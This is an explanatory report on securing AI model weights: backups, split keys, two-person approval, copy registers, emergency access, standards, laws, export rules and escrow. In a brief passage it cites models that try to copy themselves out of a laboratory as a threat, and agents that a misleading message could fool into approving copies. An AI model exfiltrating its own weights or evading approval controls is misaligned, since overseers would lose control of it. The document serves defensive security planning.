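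Outside custodians can provide stronger evidence that encrypted backups can no longer be decrypted. Suppose employees hold two shares of a 3-of-5 key and outsiders hold the other three. If the outsiders destroy their shares in front of an auditor, the employees cannot rebuild the key from their two. The auditor must still confirm that the HSM has erased its own copy and that nobody exported the key earlier.

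A readable copy may still exist elsewhere. A regulator can ask every known cloud company, tester and customer to confirm deletion, as the FTC made Rite Aid ask the companies that had received its data. But the regulator would not know to ask a former employee who took a copy home on a drive.

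## Who may make, restore or move a copy

It is much easier to record a copy when someone makes it than to find it years later. A laboratory can insist on that record only if nobody can make, open or move a copy alone, so it has to divide powers that a single administrator often holds.

### Six powers over a copy

| Power | Who might hold it | What the holder could do with this power alone |
|---|---|---|
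| Create a backup | Backup administrators | Make extra encrypted copies that they cannot read |
| Read the weights | The inference service and a few researchers | Copy the model |
| Release the key | Key custodians | Nothing, without the encrypted file |
| Restore a version | Recovery engineers | Put an old or faulty version into service |
| Move a copy | Storage and transport staff | Lose or delay an encrypted file |
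| Delete a copy | Someone outside the storage team | Destroy that copy |

Most of these powers allow only limited damage on their own. But someone who can both move a backup and release its key can make a readable copy anywhere, and someone who can delete both the primary copy and the backups can destroy the model.

Anyone who can read the whole weights file can copy it, so at SL3 RAND requires authorised users to use copy-resistant interfaces. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each deliberate copy of the full weights. No more than 20 people may be able to make copies. Some experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

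Requiring two people to copy the model together probably matters more than exactly how many people are authorized to do it. Suppose 20 people are authorized, and each has a 0.1% chance of turning dishonest in a given year. If any of them can copy the model alone, the laboratory has about a 2% chance that year of employing someone who might steal it. The chance that two of the 20 turn dishonest is about 0.02%, and they would still have to find each other.

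The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes models that try to copy themselves out of a laboratory among the threats it addresses. If AI agents run the backup system, no agent should approve a request to copy weights. At a minimum, two agents that run on the same model should not count as two approvers, since one misleading message could fool both.

A small laboratory may not have enough people to separate all six powers. It should at least have different people release keys and handle encrypted files, and give nobody the power to delete every copy.

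### One restore request

In this invented example, a storage fault damages the primary copy of version 8 of a model at 14:00. The inference servers still hold the model in memory, but any server that restarts will have nothing to load.

1. At 14:20 an engineer asks to restore version 8 from backup B-17, using a recovery server called R-4, by 20:00.
2. The service manager checks that the primary copy really is damaged and approves the request. A security officer checks that version 8 is still an approved version and that R-4 is a known, patched machine, and also approves.
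3. At 15:00 a custodian, who has no vote on the request, instructs the key service to release the key to R-4. The permission works once and expires at 20:00.
4. R-4 fetches the encrypted backup, decrypts it and compares the hash with the signed manifest.
5. The engineer loads the file into the repaired store and tests it.
6. The engineer deletes both working files from R-4. Someone who took no part in the restore then checks that they are gone.

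The approvers check different facts so that one false story is less likely to convince both. RAND points out that a spy can pretend to be anybody and make up a story to suit the listener, so an honest approver may help without realising it. If each approver accepts 5% of fraudulent requests and they judge independently, both will accept 0.25% of them. If the second approver instead accepts half of the fraudulent requests that the first accepted, that rises to 2.5%. The engineer should not choose the approvers, because a dishonest engineer would pick the least careful ones.

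The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on weights (dual authorisation). At least one must be a custodian with the highest of five levels of vetting. The draft calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can act alone. A written rule would be weaker, and so would software with an override. RAND specifically warns against a "force submit" feature that lets someone bypass the second approval. The draft also repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating these duties, which makes it harder for a corrupt pair to stay together.

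The time limit mainly stops someone from using a forgotten permission next month. It gives less protection against theft during the restore, because at 1 GB per second R-4 could read a 2 TB model nine times in the five hours between 15:00 and 20:00. Restricting the key to one release, on one named machine, does more to prevent such a theft.

Every step should go into a log on a separate system that neither the engineer nor R-4's administrators can edit. If the log were on the restored system, the restore could roll it back and erase the record of the request. At SL2, RAND calls for log storage that accepts new entries but not edits. SL4 adds hardware protection for the logs.

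The restore created an encrypted working file, a readable working file and a new primary copy. Only the new primary copy should remain. Deleting the working files might still leave a copy behind, because R-4 may have taken an automatic snapshot at 18:00, while the readable file was on its disk. The person checking the deletion has to look for snapshots and crash dumps as well as the working files. It is better to turn off both snapshots and crash dumps on recovery servers before the restore begins.

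### The copy register

A copy register is an inventory of every copy of the weights, with its place, owner, key and deletion date. At 16:00 in the example, it would contain these entries:

| Copy of version 8 | Place | Owner | Key | Delete by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged primary copy | Main store | Head of inference | Main store's key | After the investigation |
| Backup B-17 | Second site | Backup manager | Backup key 31 | One year after withdrawal |
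| Encrypted working file | R-4 | Recovery engineer | Backup key 31 | 20:00 today |
| Readable working file | R-4 | Recovery engineer | None needed | 20:00 today |

A useful register also records the hash of each file and the copy it came from. If the laboratory later finds a backdoor in B-17, staff can trace every copy made from it. The system that releases keys should create the entry automatically, because an engineer may forget to.

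At SL2, RAND requires more than a list of copies: a laboratory must either prevent staff from making copies that break its rules or regularly search its network for them. A search finds copies made carelessly more easily than copies someone has hidden. Software can look for the hash of a known weight file, but the hash changes if someone compresses the model, trains it further or encrypts it. Looking for very large files catches some of these altered copies, unless a thief has split the file into small pieces.

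Comparing the register with an independent search gives a rough estimate of how many copies the register is missing. Suppose the register lists 40 copies and the search finds 30, of which 27 are on the list. The register then seems to cover about 90% of copies, which suggests that about 44 exist. The search found three of the roughly four unlisted copies, so about one is still unknown. This estimate assumes that the search finds listed and unlisted copies equally well. Deliberately hidden copies are harder to find, so the true number is probably higher.

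A search of the laboratory's own network cannot find a copy on a former employee's drive or show what a partner did with its copy. It is also impractical to list each copy in the memory of thousands of inference servers, so the laboratory can instead register the group of servers and the model version it runs.

The register needs protection because a thief could use it to find the weakest copy. It also needs a backup, but if staff restore last week's version, the register will omit every copy made since then. They can recover the missing entries by replaying the log of key releases and transfers from the separate system.

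### When an outage puts pressure on staff

Emergency access, which engineers often call "break glass" access, is set up in advance so that people can bypass normal approval when waiting would cause serious harm. RAND is particularly concerned about it because it bypasses many defences at once and may give access to every relevant encryption key. Some people with this access work in legal or compliance departments and may be easier to deceive than security staff.

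RAND also describes attackers who disrupt an important service so that staff will bypass defences in their hurry to repair it. For example, engineers might connect a debugging device to a system that should stay isolated. One expert told RAND that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year on secret networks that test themselves for leaks, so an attacker may only have to wait for a mistake.

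In AI training, much of the pressure to skip approval comes from the cost of idle chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 16,000 idle GPUs cost $32,000 an hour. Waiting four hours for proper approval would cost $128,000, about 0.2% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. Avoiding a loss of that size is rarely a good reason to risk the whole model.

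| Method | Speed | Resistance to a dishonest insider |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Minutes if approvers are on call, otherwise hours | Strong, because the insider has to deceive or recruit someone else |
| Delayed access | The length of the delay, such as 12 hours | Moderate, because someone has to notice the request and object |
| Review afterwards | Immediate | Weak against theft, because the insider already has the weights |

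Review afterwards works for actions that the laboratory can reverse. An engineer who suspects a theft at 03:00 should be able to suspend a key or disconnect a server without asking anybody, because the laboratory can restore access in the morning if the engineer was wrong. Later review is not enough for opening a backup, because the laboratory cannot take the weights back if it finds that the engineer was lying.

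Prior approval can be quick enough if the laboratory has several approvers on call. If each has an 80% chance of answering within 15 minutes, two specific people will both answer in that time 64% of the time, while at least two of five will answer 99% of the time. These figures assume that approvers' chances of answering are independent, which would not hold if they all slept at the same hours or relied on the same phone network. The system should assign the request to whoever is available, so that the engineer still cannot choose the approvers.

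Delayed access suits the rare case in which no approver can be reached. The system announces the request to everyone concerned and grants it after 12 hours unless someone objects. An insider could file the request on a holiday and hope nobody reads the message, so the announcement should also go to people outside the company or in other time zones. A disaster that cuts off all the approvers may also prevent them from objecting.

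RAND's SL5 benchmark is stricter. It bars alternative access and key retrieval systems, and puts security well ahead of availability. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical production fault. A laboratory that follows this policy must accept longer outages and possibly the permanent loss of a model. That may be right for a research model, but NIST's discussion of dual authorisation, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, advises organisations to consider the risk of waiting when public safety needs an immediate response. If a hospital or emergency service depends on the model, keeping a simpler model in reserve is safer than keeping a secret way into the backups.

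Any emergency credential should work only once, on a named system, and using it should alert more than one team. The laboratory should replace it after every use, including drills.

### What standards say about backups

Few standards treat a model's backup as both protection against loss and a target for theft. The most direct requirement is in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. Its backup control, reproduced in NIST Mapper's *System Backup (CP-9)*, requires organisations to back up their data, systems and documentation, and to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the backups. The control applies at all three of NIST's baselines, from low to high. An optional addition, CP-9(7), requires two people to authorise the deletion of chosen backups.

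CP-9 is sound but general. It lets each organisation decide what to back up and how often, and it was not written for files whose theft is irreversible. A laboratory could comply by copying every checkpoint every night, although the earlier calculations suggest that most of those copies would add more risk than they remove.

The 2024 benchmarks from RAND have nearly the opposite weakness, because they control copying much more closely than recovery. SL1 includes "backup and recovery tools", but these are for removing compromised devices and accounts quickly, not for restoring weights. SL2 requires the laboratory to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, which RAND calls a prerequisite for many other controls.

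A later RAND guide, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), covers security at each stage of an AI system's life and is meant to help organisations choose safeguards in proportion to their risks. For the deployment stage, RAND recommends regular backups of model weights in secure locations and lists them as a defence against model theft. A backup helps a laboratory recover if a thief also deletes or alters the original, but it does nothing to stop the theft. Encryption and restricted access, which the guide lists alongside backups, do make theft harder. The guide also recommends a central inventory, but only for models in production, so old checkpoints and research copies could be left out.

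RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) develops RAND's third security level into a more detailed framework. It adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53 to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them to be introduced in stages over six to 12 months. A laboratory that adopts the framework should check its treatment of backups against CP-9, because a control chosen to stop theft may not ensure recovery.

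In NIST's draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson discuss recovery in the context of training. They recommend spare hardware, monitoring and checkpoints so that long jobs can continue after a fault. They also describe how the surviving machines can recover from some failures without a checkpoint by recomputing only the lost part of a training step. For access, they recommend a technical mechanism that requires final human approval for critical actions. The draft has no separate control for backups, so the laboratory has to decide whether to treat a restore or a bulk copy as a critical action.

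The ten families of controls in the first version of the SL5 draft do not include contingency planning, the family that contains CP-9. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so the omission does not mean that Thiergart and colleagues consider backups unimportant. They say that SL5 will also need most controls from existing high-security standards, and they plan to build the full version on Impact Level 6, the US defence department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. According to myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*, separation of duties applies from Impact Level 4 upwards, but dual authorisation appears only at Level 6. Two-person approval is therefore unusually strict even in defence computing.

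| Document | What it offers for custody | What it leaves to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 benchmarks | Centralised copies at SL2 and several approvers per copy at SL3 | How many backups to keep and how to restore them |
| RAND's lifecycle guide | Regular weight backups and an inventory of production models | Who may restore a copy |
| RAND's SL3 framework | 262 controls against criminals and insiders | Defence against leading state agencies |
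| SP 800-53, control CP-9 | Regular backups, with protection for their secrecy and integrity | Anything specific to model weights |
| Guo and Tomlinson's draft | Checkpoints for training and human approval of critical actions | Protection of separate backups |
| Thiergart and colleagues' draft | Two authorised people for operations on weights | Contingency planning, in the first version |

The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed widely used standards and found that they do not sufficiently cover integrity and access controls for checkpoints. It recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. This seems the most practical approach for now.

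NIST is working on its own additions to SP 800-53 for AI, including a set for developers. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists model weights among the components the additions will address. The project was still in development in October 2026, when NIST renamed it to follow a presidential order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Outsiders also need an agreed way to check whether a laboratory follows any of these documents. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked auditing protocols for AI companies seventh in importance among the field's tasks.

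### Legal duties

The European Union comes closest to requiring a copy register. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where they store the weights. They also agree to prevent copying to devices they do not manage, and to set up alerts for it. These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so they also cover a retired model in a vault. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

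A register of devices and locations is less detailed than a register of copies. It could record that a storage system in Dublin holds weights without recording that the system holds 400 checkpoints. A laboratory that has to delete one model needs the register of copies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, including by their own staff. The law does not require them to list copies or test backups. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the definition covers theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft that had not harmed anyone might therefore have no duty to report it under that provision.

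New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Although the reporting duty does not itself require a register of copies, the deadline is a practical reason to keep one, because a laboratory can hardly investigate a suspected leak in three days if it first has to find out how many copies it had.

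### When a backup crosses a border

A backup in another country protects a model from a disaster at home, but under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending it there may count as an export even if the same company owns the machines at both ends. Letting a foreign national read controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export. A laboratory therefore has to consider the nationality of its administrators and key custodians as well as the location of its disks.

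The regulations make an exception for encrypted backups. Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end, the encryption meets a set standard, and the owner does not intentionally store it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The exception does not cover decryption, so if the home site burns down and staff restore the model abroad, the restore may need a licence even though the encrypted backup did not. The laboratory should settle the licence question in advance, because an application could take far longer than the recovery time objective allows.

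US policy on whether model weights are controlled technology has changed. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

More recent US restrictions focus on chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This could affect recovery, because a Chinese laboratory might have an intact copy of its model in another country but be unable to use the chips it had planned to run it on.

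China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but doesn't cover foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore serve foreign customers from a data centre at home, but might need a licence to keep a standby copy abroad. The draft exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

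These rules push laboratories towards keeping every copy in one country. This is a modest restriction in a large country, where two sites can be thousands of kilometres apart. A laboratory in a small country may have to either get a licence to keep a copy abroad or accept a second site exposed to the same flood, power failure or war as the first.

### Escrow agents

An outside custodian can keep a model available if the laboratory fails, or stop the laboratory from acting alone, but the custodian could also leak the model. At SL3, RAND allows no third-party service to access the weights. An arrangement within this limit would give outsiders encrypted files or shares of a key, but never enough of both to decrypt the weights.

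Software companies have long used escrow agents, who hold a product's source code and release it to customers if the company goes out of business or stops maintaining the product. An agent could hold an encrypted model in the same way, while a law firm held the key. The agent could confirm that the file still existed and matched its recorded hash, but could not tell whether it contained the right model, or any model at all, without decrypting it.

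The laboratory and the escrow agent could test the escrow copy by restoring it on an isolated machine that the laboratory controls. The agent would watch the model answer test questions without receiving the weights. They would have to repeat the test for each new version, since a copy of a model that customers stopped using two years ago would be little help to them.

The contract also has to define when the agent may release the model. Bankruptcy is fairly easy to verify, but a customer and a laboratory may disagree about whether a long outage counts as abandonment. Someone has to settle such disputes, and the customer has to trust that person as well as the agent. If the model is dangerous, it may be better for the agent to release it only to a company that can meet the same security level, even if the customer has paid for a copy.

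### A laboratory that runs out of money

Insolvency can weaken custody before anyone sells the weights. Staff who hold shares of the decryption key leave, security contracts lapse, and a cloud company may close an unpaid account. A laboratory can prepare by paying for its backup storage several years ahead and giving some key shares to people who do not work for it. A court-appointed administrator would then find both the files and enough key holders to decrypt them.

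An insolvent company's weights may be its most valuable asset, so the administrator has a reason to sell them to the highest bidder. The court can make the sale conditional on the buyer's promise to protect the model, but neither the court nor the buyer can guarantee that the buyer receives the only copies. The buyer has to trust the old company's register of copies and its departing employees, some of whom may be angry about unpaid wages.

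A buyer should make new encrypted copies under its own keys, check their hashes, and have the seller destroy the old copies and keys. Otherwise, former custodians could still open a backup after the sale. The parties should also agree on who will hold the models the buyer does not want, because the new owner could refuse to pay for storing retired models despite an earlier promise to preserve them.

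### Custody between countries

Governments that agree to limit AI development might want shared control over a dangerous model. If two countries each hold half of a key, neither can decrypt the backup alone, but either can make it permanently unreadable by refusing to cooperate. With a third custodian and a rule that any two can act, the backup can still be decrypted if one refuses. Each country then has to accept that the other two custodians could restore the model against its wishes.

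Splitting the key controls only the copies encrypted with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check one another's behaviour, assuming that well-resourced governments will try to cheat. One approach Scher and Thiergart find promising is to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor it closely. Inspectors would still have to trust that nobody had copied the model before monitoring began.

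Some checks would create further copies. A verifier might rerun part of a declared training job, which could mean moving a checkpoint to a data centre that every party trusts not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Another proposal would attach a secure processor to each AI chip to save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. Those snapshots could contain weights, so the agreement would need rules on who may read them and when to delete them.

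Trusted execution environments could reduce the trust required. Two countries could approve a program in advance and let only that program use the weights, without either seeing the other's secrets. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and most of the methods they review need years of development. Physical inspection could start sooner. Foreign inspectors could count chips and install cameras, though a country worried about theft may not want inspectors near its models.
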